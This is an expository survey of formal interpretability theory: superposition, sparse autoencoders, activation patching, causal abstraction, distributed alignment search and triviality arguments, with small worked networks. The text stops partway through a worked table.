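# Formal theories of neural network interpretability as work for logicians and mathematicians

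## What do these theories try to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural testing, in which a researcher feeds inputs to a model and looks only at what comes out. A behavioural test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and the survey lists showing that an ability is absent among the tasks that require looking inside the model.

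Most interpretability research is experimental, but three parts of it rest on definitions and proofs: causal abstraction, the theory of computation in superposition, and the geometry of feature representations. All three share a small set of terms.

### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, and each of its layers turns the list it receives into a new one. Each number in the new list comes from its own neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Theorists mostly work with ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which usually stay fixed afterwards.

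A layer's activation on a given input is the list of numbers the layer produces. This list is a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron, and much of the theory is geometry in that space.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, with three neurons and no biases:

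- neuron 1 computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- neuron 2 computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- neuron 3 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The output is half the sum of the three neurons' activations. On the inputs 5 and 3, the totals before ReLU are 2, −2 and 8. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the activation is (2, 0, 8) and the output is 10/2 = 5. On 3 and 5 the activation is (0, 2, 8) and the output is again 5. Without ReLU, the first two neurons would cancel each other and the network would output 4, the average of the two inputs.

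A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a network built from such layers in which every neuron receives every number from the layer before. Each layer turns a vector x into ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases.

Language models contain other components besides MLPs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes for non-experts how these models process text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model assigns each token a vector and refines that vector layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, while the MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. The model then uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.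 The theorems about computation in superposition mostly concern MLPs without attention, so they describe only part of a real language model.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Barez and colleagues instead use the word for the structure inside the network that corresponds to the property, and others use it for the units that a particular tool extracts.

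Single neurons are the obvious place to look for features, and researchers have found some in language models that take high values on French text or program code. Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they take high values on several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. A label for such a neuron would have to list all of these kinds, and the list might never be complete.

Researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions, or more generally flat subspaces, in activation space. If the feature "French" has a direction φ, the activation extends further along φ when the feature is stronger. A researcher can measure the feature by projecting the activation onto φ, and can try to strengthen or weaken it by adding or subtracting a multiple of φ. On the strong version, an activation is approximately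 a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, with nothing important left over. On the weak version, only some concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples to the strong version.

A layer can also represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, which is called superposition. A space with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 directions exactly at right angles to one another, but it has many more that are nearly so. Superposition causes interference, which means that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

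Superposition causes few errors when features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one input. Sparsity is plausible for text, since hardly any sentence is at once in French, about chess and part of a legal contract. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature f is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, as long as at most one is present. When both are present, h = 1 − 1 = 0, which is also its value when neither is present, so the two cases can't be distinguished.

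How much that matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on one input in 10,000, and the shared code fails only on those. A network that used the number for only one feature would be wrong on one input in 100. If each feature is instead present half the time, the shared code fails on a quarter of all inputs.

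Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a network that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with its own neuron, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, which remains a hypothesis in large language models, though a widely used one.

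### Two experimental tools

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its first half multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights and applies ReLU to produce one coefficient per dictionary entry. Its second half multiplies each entry's direction by its coefficient and sums the results. Training penalises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. It also penalises the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers don't specify the directions in advance; people or other models label them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each coefficient is high. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34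 million entries. On an average token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the originals. One entry was active both on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another and observes how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.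 If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers usually repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Patching tests whether the network uses the information in an activation, while a projection or an autoencoder shows only what that information is.

### Why researchers want a theory

Anyone with access to a neural network can list every weight and recompute every activation, and Geiger and colleagues point out that this means knowing all the low-level causal facts. People who study brains, economies or the weather have no comparable knowledge of their subjects. But a list of billions of weights doesn't explain the network to a human reader. The reader wants a short account in familiar concepts, and needs a way to tell whether it is true of the network or only a "just-so" story that happens to fit.

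The three-neuron network shows how easily a story can fit. Suppose someone proposes that neurons 1 and 2 determine which input is larger, and that the network then copies that input to the output. Someone else proposes that neurons 1 and 2 hold the gap between the inputs, that neuron 3 holds their sum, and that the output is half of gap plus sum. Both accounts predict the correct output for every pair of positive numbers, so no amount of ordinary testing will separate them. Patching will. Run the network on 5 and 3, but replace the values of neurons 1 and 2 with the ones they had on 1 and 4:

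| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 5 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Inputs 1 and 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Inputs 5 and 3, neurons 1 and 2 from the other run | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

In the run on 1 and 4, the second number was larger, so the copying account predicts that the patched network will output its own second input, 3. It outputs 5.5, half of 3 + 8, as the gap-and-sum account predicts. The copying account is therefore wrong about the mechanism, even though it is simple and natural and correctly predicts every output of the unpatched network.

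The danger is worse with real language models because people find patterns so readily. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model from Google. Annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest along a direction in activation space and said whether they saw a common pattern. They saw one for 80% of the model's own neurons and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random collections of sentences. The patterns were presumably real regularities in the sentences, but finding one gave no evidence about whether the network used that direction.

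Automated scoring has not removed the problem. According to the same survey, Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether their dictionary entries captured the model's computations. Better experiments help, but someone also has to define what counts as a correct explanation and work out what a network of a given size could compute.

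### Three theories

Causal abstraction concerns the first of these. It is a theory of when a neural network counts as running a given algorithm. Researchers test this with interventions of the kind in the table. They change a value inside the network, change the corresponding step of the algorithm, and compare the effects. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a common language for many of the field's methods, including patching and sparse autoencoders.

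The theory of computation in superposition is about how much a network can do when it has more features than neurons. Part of the theory covers storage, meaning how wide a layer must be for a simple function to recover every feature from it, and the rest covers calculation. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) observe that earlier models of superposition either involved almost no computation or did some of it outside superposition. They study how a network can compute new features from old ones while both sets stay in superposition.

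Researchers who study the geometry of feature representations ask what shapes concepts take in activation space, and what in the data or the training produces those shapes. They start from exceptions to the simple picture in which each feature is one direction. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week around a circle.

### Growth rates

Many of the results, especially those on superposition, describe how fast the number of neurons must grow as the number of features grows. They use standard asymptotic notation, which ignores constant factors and small cases.

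The logical AND of two features is a new feature that is present only when both of them are. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m features, so a network with a separate neuron for each pair needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Theorists write this number as O(m²), which means that for large m it is at most some constant times m². They use Ω for lower bounds, so a proof that a task requires Ω(m) neurons shows that, for large m, every network of the kind under study needs at least some positive constant times m neurons to do it. When the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, they establish how fast the required number of neurons grows with m.

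A tilde, as in Õ(√m), means that the author is also ignoring powers of the logarithm of m. Logarithms grow so slowly that this makes little difference to the comparison when m is large enough, but m may have to be very large. One of the constructions by Hänni and colleagues has a width that grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, a factor that the tilde hides. Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor is about 25 billion for a million features, taking logarithms to base 2. A theorem of this kind can therefore be correct without giving a usable estimate for any existing network.

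Logicians and pure mathematicians also work on definitions, constructions and bounds, so a practical question is whether anyone pays a meaningful number of people with that training to do this work.

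## When does a neural network count as running a given algorithm?

Psychologists use a small puzzle to test abstract reasoning. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not. An obvious way to solve it is to compare the objects in the first pair, compare those in the second, and then compare the two results.

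A neural network can learn to solve the puzzle too, but correct answers alone don't show that it makes the three comparisons. According to causal abstraction, it makes them if we can match parts of the network to steps of the algorithm so that interfering with a part always has the same effect as interfering with the matching step.

### Algorithms and networks as causal models

The definition treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, or mechanism, that fixes its value from the others. The three-comparison algorithm has seven variables, each of them 0 or 1. A₁ to A₄ stand for the four objects. B₁ records whether A₁ and A₂ match, B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄, and C records whether B₁ and B₂ match. All three comparisons have the same mechanism, the XNOR logic gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0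 when they differ.

Running the model means starting from the inputs and computing forward. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0, meaning "no". Geiger, Harding and Icard write Run(M) for the full list of values that the variables of a model M take when M runs.

A neural network fits the definition as it stands, with its neurons as the variables and their weighted sums and ReLUs as the mechanisms. Turing machines also fit it, with the cells of the tape as variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard deliberately leave the meaning of "algorithm" open, and require only that an algorithm have some causal reading of this kind.

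A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If someone fixes B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C changes from 0 to 1 on the input above. Supplying an input is also a hard intervention, on the variables that have no causes inside the model. Behavioural testing is therefore the special case in which a researcher intervenes only on the inputs.

### When two models agree

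The central definition predates its use in interpretability. It comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which defines when a detailed causal model and a coarse one describe the same system. The paper's opening example is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Experiments with diets that raised it gave contradictory results, because the total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the risk, so no model containing only the total can agree with the detailed one.

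Their condition for success, exact transformation, uses two maps. One, τ, turns states of the low-level model L into states of the high-level model H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard, H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every low-level intervention i that ω covers. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention, applies it to the algorithm and runs that. Both routes have to end in the same place.

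Rubenstein and colleagues also require that every high-level intervention have at least one low-level counterpart, and that ω respect the order in which interventions build on one another. For example, removing two light bulbs from a room builds on removing one of them, so the high-level counterpart of removing two must either build on the counterpart of removing one or be identical to it.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that exact transformations can connect models that most people would consider significantly different. A convenient choice of probabilities can hide the differences, and so can a convenient choice of ω, because the definition doesn't tie ω to τ. They therefore proposed a series of stricter definitions. The first drops the probabilities, the second also makes τ determine ω, and the third, strong abstraction, also requires a counterpart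 for every possible intervention on the high-level model. The strictest, constructive abstraction, adds that each high-level variable must correspond to its own group of low-level variables.

One of their examples has 99 voters who respond to two campaign advertisements. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33, and the final count with the winner's name. Both models give the same effect for running either advertisement, so the coarse model is an exact transformation if those are the only interventions allowed. But it has no intervention that corresponds to fixing one voter's vote, because the group's total would still depend on the other 32. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) returns to a conjecture from the same work, roughly that strong abstraction implies constructive abstraction.

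### Grouping neurons into variables

Interpretability researchers mostly use constructive abstraction, which divides the network's neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover group for neurons that correspond to no variable. Each variable also has a map from the joint values of its group to the values of the variable. These choices determine τ and ω, and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the equation then holds.

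Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand for which it does. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. With inputs x₁ to x₄, the first hidden layer computes

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is positive, so their sum is the size of the gap between x₁ and x₂. Call it g, and call the corresponding gap in the second pair g′. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(g − g′), ReLU(g′ − g), g and g′. The output neuron weights these four numbers by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

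y = ReLU(|g − g′| − 0.99(g + g′)).

An output of zero means "yes" and a positive output means "no". If every input is 0 or 1, then so is every gap, and there are only four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | g | g′ | Total before ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
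| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

Readers who look up the example may find the last two weights printed as +0.99, but the example works only if they are −0.99. With +0.99, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give 1.98 and so "no", although both pairs differ and the answer should be "yes". A larger version of the network in the 2023 work by Geiger and colleagues has the minus signs.

The matching between the network and the algorithm pairs each input neuron with one of A₁ to A₄. B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, with value 1 if the two neurons are equal and 0 if they aren't. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and C is 1 when the output is zero. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover group. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such matching breaks down into three operations, all of which occur here. Marginalisation removes the second hidden layer. Merging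 variables combines h₁ and h₂ into one variable whose values are pairs of numbers. Merging values then treats the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "different".

Researchers test the matching with an interchange intervention, the theory's name for activation patching. They replace some values in the network's run on one input, the base, with values from its run on another, the source. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 1), the first hidden layer is also (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is 0.01, or "no". For any source that begins with 1, 0, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Copying these two values into the base run changes the hidden layer to (1, 0, 0, 1). Both gaps are then 1, the total is −1.98 and the output is 0, or "yes".

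The circuit predicts this. The source has B₁ = 0 and the base has B₂ = 0, so the swapped circuit compares 0 with 0 and outputs 1. The base input is unchanged and still has one matching pair and one that doesn't match, but the network gives the output it would give if both pairs differed, because h₁ and h₂ are its only record of the first pair.

Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on the two gaps, so for 0/1 inputs the four rows of the table cover every possible swap, and the circuit describes the network exactly. It can fail for other inputs. The input (1000, 0, 1, 0) contains two unequal pairs, but the total is 999 − 990.99 = 8.01 and the network wrongly answers "no". This happens whenever both gaps are positive and one is more than 199 times the other. Constructive abstraction allows for such limits by leaving the maps undefined on values that no permitted input produces,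 so the explanation is not guaranteed to hold for other inputs.

For the larger network, Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks the swaps by brute force. The code uses three shapes as objects, which gives 81 possible inputs. Swapping both comparisons at once, from two different sources, therefore gives 81³ = 531,441 cases. A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all this way.

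### Features spread over several neurons

The hand-built network keeps each comparison in its own neurons, which trained networks seldom do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that computes the AND of two inputs. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

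- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the four possible inputs the sum is 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so the output is always correct. Suppose someone matches h₁ to the first input and h₂ to the second. Take the base (0, 1) and copy in h₁ from the source (1, 1). The algorithm now has two true inputs and outputs "true". The network has h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which sum to only 1.54, so it outputs "false". The matching therefore fails, even though both inputs can be recovered exactly from h₁ and h₂ together.

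Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees solves the problem. In the new coordinates, the hidden layer is (x₁, x₂). If we copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate back to the original axes, the neurons become (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

This swap changed both neurons to change one quantity, and their new values depend partly on what the base run had already computed. A hard intervention can't do that, because it discards the old mechanism. Earlier theory also required the groups of neurons not to overlap. Geiger and colleagues removed this requirement by allowing interventionals, which are functions from old mechanisms to new ones. Unrestricted interventionals can turn any model into any other model with the same variables, so the theory admits only sets of them that behave like hard interventions.

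Hard interventions obey two laws. Fixing two different variables gives the same result in either order, and fixing one variable twice leaves only the second value. A set of operations is an intervention algebra if combining them works exactly as it does for the hard interventions on some set of variables. Replacing a 0/1 variable's mechanism with its negation breaks the second law, because doing it twice restores the original model.

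Geiger and colleagues also give an example in which the algebra reveals variables not listed in the model. Suppose a variable holds a whole number, and consider the operations that overwrite one of its digits. Changing the tens digit of 472 to 5 and the units digit to 9 gives 459 in either order. Changing the tens digit to 5 and then to 1 gives 412. The operations obey both laws, so each digit acts as a separate variable even though the model stores a single number. The same structure occurs in the semantics of first-order logic, where one changes an assignment of values to variables one variable at a time.

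A translation re-describes a model's state in new variables using a bijection τ, so the original state can always be recovered. Any invertible change of coordinates, such as the 20-degree rotation, is a translation. Geiger and colleagues prove that every translation is an exact transformation, and that the operations on the old model that correspond to hard interventions on the new one form an intervention algebra. A translation that re-describes a layer's activations before someone matches them to an algorithm's variables is called an alignment map. "Alignment" here refers to this matching, not to aligning AI with human values.

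### Implementation as abstraction under translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system L implements an algorithm H if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L, where the translation comes from a suitable class. The researcher first re-describes the network's activations without losing information, then groups the new variables, which usually loses some. Geiger, Harding and Icard see this definition as a precise version of an older idea in philosophy, defended by David Chalmers among others, that implementing a computation means mirroring its causal structure.

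Whether a network counts as running a given algorithm depends largely on which class of translations is allowed. Most interpretability work uses linear ones, and a rotation is enough for the puzzle with two pairs. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build the linear representation hypothesis into the theory. They treat the question of which translations a given network needs as empirical.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use a second small circuit to show how different two circuits can look when one translates into the other. In this circuit, D₁ compares the first pair, as B₁ did, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. D₁ influences nothing, and no variable compares the second pair. Although this doesn't look like the three-comparison algorithm, B₂ can be recovered as the XNOR of D₁ and D₂. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), for instance, D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which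 gives B₂ = 0, as before. Replacing D₂ with this XNOR is a bijection, and the translated model is exactly the original three-gate circuit.

Setting B₁ to 1 is a single change in the original circuit, but the corresponding operation in the other circuit fixes D₁ at 1 and also rewires D₂ so that it compares only A₃ and A₄. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit implements the algorithm if the class of translations is wide enough, but they doubt that calling it an implementation explains much. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that the definition is nearly empty if the class has no limits.

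### Measuring partial agreement

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers need a graded measure. To compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a researcher runs the network and the algorithm on one input (the base), replaces corresponding internal values in each with the values they take on another input (the source), and counts how often the final answers agree across many such pairs. If the source is always identical to the base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

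The hand-built network shows what a mistaken matching does to the score. With B₁ matched to h₁ and h₂ together, IIA is 100%. Suppose someone overlooks h₂ and matches B₁ to h₁ alone. There are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source:

- If the source's first pair is (1, 0), which is true of a quarter of sources, h₁ carries the difference over and the answers always agree.
- If it is (0, 1), h₁ is 0 and carries nothing over, so the answers agree only when the base's own first pair is (0, 1), a quarter of the time.
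- If the source's first pair matches, the answers agree unless the base's first pair is (0, 1), so three quarters of the time.

The total is 11/16, or about 69%. In this network, that score means the researcher has found half of the right group of neurons. It sounds like partial success because guessing on a yes/no task would score roughly 50%.

IIA is an average, so it is a weak guarantee where rare failures matter. A score of 99% could mean that the explanation fails on a few scattered inputs or that it always fails on one kind of input. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), offer a measure based on the largest disagreement, which would expose such a case. Geiger and colleagues give a general definition that covers both measures and leaves three choices to the researcher: how to score the similarity of two outcomes, how often to sample each intervention,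 and how to summarise the scores. They suggest that, for safety reasons, some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful explanation while others don't.

### Searching for the alignment

The right rotation was known in advance in the AND example, but researchers have to find it for a trained network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to do this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as a "what-then-where" method: the researcher first proposes an algorithm, then looks for where the network might be running it.

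1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables should occupy.
2. Run the network on a base input and on one source for each variable. Rotate the layer's activations, overwrite each variable's dimensions in the base run with those from its source, rotate back, and let the base run finish.
3. Perform the same swap in the algorithm and note its answer.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network gives that answer more often, and repeat.

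Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with an extra set of dimensions for activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to the two-pair puzzle, which they call hierarchical equality. They trained a three-layer ReLU network on the task, representing each object as a random vector, and the network solved it perfectly on vectors outside its training data. They then tested the three-comparison algorithm against two alternatives that also always give the correct answer. One compares only the first pair before the final step, and the other stores only the first object. The IIA scores below are for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable,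 except for the last two rows, which are general baselines.

| Algorithm and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First comparison only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object only, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both comparisons, nearest match without rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Both comparisons, brute-force search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

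In the first layer, the three-comparison algorithm fits perfectly under a rotation but rather badly without one. One dimension per comparison was enough for a score of 0.88. In later layers the fit drops to near chance, presumably because the network has combined the comparisons by then. The brute-force search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons, so another match without rotation could score higher than the one it found.

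The scores have some weaknesses as evidence. They are the best of three runs, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the same data they used to find the rotation. The 0.90 in the second row is also lower than it should be. A rotation that works for both comparisons works for either of them alone, so a perfect score in the first row implies that a nearly perfect rotation exists for the second, but gradient descent apparently didn't find it. A low score from DAS may therefore reflect a failed search rather than the absence of the algorithm from the network.

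High scores might also arise because the search can find structure in anything. As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which answered the puzzle at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks. The score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains many accidental patterns that the search can find. This is not a concern for the perfect score above, which came from a layer of 16 neurons, but language models have much wider layers.

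A perfect score can also fail to show what a variable holds. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues further trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, and DAS found a match with an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers.

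They then searched inside the matched dimensions with a second rotation to see whether the variable for the relation between the words was made of simpler parts. The dimensions split into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was storing the two words side by side, and something later in the network presumably worked out how they were related. The same check on the puzzle with two pairs scored 0.51, which is chance, so that network does seem to store whether two objects match without storing the objects themselves. Before this check, the two variables had looked equally well supported.

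DAS also requires the researcher to guess how many dimensions a variable needs and repeat the search for each guess. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu et al., 2023) replaced the guess with a learned mask. Each rotated dimension gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source, and training adjusts the weights along with the rotation. This made the method practical for Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Wu and colleagues found a match in Alpaca for the true-or-false variables of a simple numerical reasoning task.

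### Existing methods as special cases

Geiger and colleagues propose a common language that treats many of the field's methods as special cases of causal abstraction. Zhang (2024) complains in a short survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, that the theory mainly formalises existing methods. The description is fair, but formalising them can clarify what an experiment's result commits a researcher to.

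Patching in an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt makes a model place the Colosseum in Paris. The corresponding high-level model is a chain of three variables, in which the prompt affects the activation and the activation affects the answer. Because the chain has no direct link from prompt to answer, it predicts that swapping the activation has exactly the same effect on the answer as swapping the whole prompt. One successful patch tests that prediction for only one pair of prompts. The chain also doesn't specify what the activation represents. A researcher who thinks it represents the city rather than the landmark needs a richer algorithm, with a variable for the city, and has to test further swaps. For instance, an activation from a prompt about the Louvre should then have the same effect as the one from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

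Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. It also fits the framework, but Geiger and colleagues warn that successful steering may show how to control a network without showing how the network normally works, because the vector can push the activation to values that no input ever produces.

A sparse autoencoder serves as the translation, and its coefficients are the new variables. Geiger and colleagues say that if it always reconstructed the original activation exactly, its encoder would be a bijective translation, and each dictionary entry would be a variable that one could match to a step of an algorithm. In practice the reconstruction is never exact, so the autoencoder is only an approximate transformation, and conclusions about its entries apply only approximately to the network.

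Even perfect reconstruction would not satisfy the definition of a translation, which requires a bijection between activations and all combinations of values of the new variables. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, and the encoder is continuous, so it cannot map the space of activations one-to-one onto the higher-dimensional space of coefficients. Some combinations of coefficients therefore correspond to no activation. If a researcher changes one coefficient, decodes the result and encodes it again, other coefficients may also change, which breaks the independence that an intervention algebra requires.

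## Can any algorithm be read into any network?

Philosophers have asked the same question about physical objects. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a finite set of states, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. For example, a machine might pass through state A, then B, then A again. The atoms in a rock keep moving, so the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can label its state at noon A, its state a minute later B, and the one a minute after that A, and the rock's history then matches the machine's. If such a match is enough for running a computation, everything runs every computation, and we learn nothing about a brain when we are told that it runs one. Philosophers call these triviality arguments, and Geiger, Harding and Icard trace an earlier version to Ian Hinckfuss.

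David Chalmers answered that an implementation has to satisfy stricter conditions. The labels on the rock describe only what happened, but they should also correctly describe what would have happened if the machine had been in another state. The machine's state should also have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations among those parts should mirror the machine's rules.

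Constructive abstraction meets both demands, since it tests interventions and assigns each variable its own group of neurons. But with trained networks, researchers usually apply an alignment map first. The map then determines what counts as a "part", so Chalmers's second condition is only as strict as the limits on the map.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such limits the old problem returns. Their main theorem has five assumptions:

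- **Countable inputs.** One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- **Input-injective layers.** No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- **Output-surjective layers.** At every layer, and for each possible answer, some activation makes the rest of the network give that answer without a tie.
- **Matchable orderings.** The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
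- **A network that solves the task.** Its answer is correct on every input.

Given these conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm match the network perfectly under every intervention that sets a variable to a value it takes on some input, including values that arise during other such interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures the match under these interventions, so the IIA is 100%.

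Because of the fifth assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm for the task that the network solves. Nobody can use the theorem to find a chess program in a network that adds numbers. Interpretability researchers want to say how a network gets its answers, and the theorem casts doubt on such claims.

A small example shows how the proof works. A network should output "yes" if two bits, x₁ and x₂, are equal. One of its layers holds two numbers. The first, u, is 1 if the bits are equal and −1 if they differ, and the second, v, is a copy of x₁. The rest of the network uses only u, and outputs "yes" when it is positive, so the network has already compared the bits by this layer.

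Another algorithm has only stored x₁ at this point, and compares it with x₂ afterwards. Matching the stored bit to v fails because swapping v never changes the output, so the network and the algorithm agree only when the two inputs have the same x₁, which is half the time. No rotation gives a perfect match either. Copying the stored bit from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) makes the algorithm compare 1 with 0 and output "no". But a swap along any single direction leaves u at 0.5 or more, so the network still outputs "yes".

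An arbitrary map succeeds. It begins by giving each of the four activations a code made of two numbers, either of which is enough to identify the input:

| Bits x₁, x₂ | Activation (u, v) | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| 1, 0 | (−1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |

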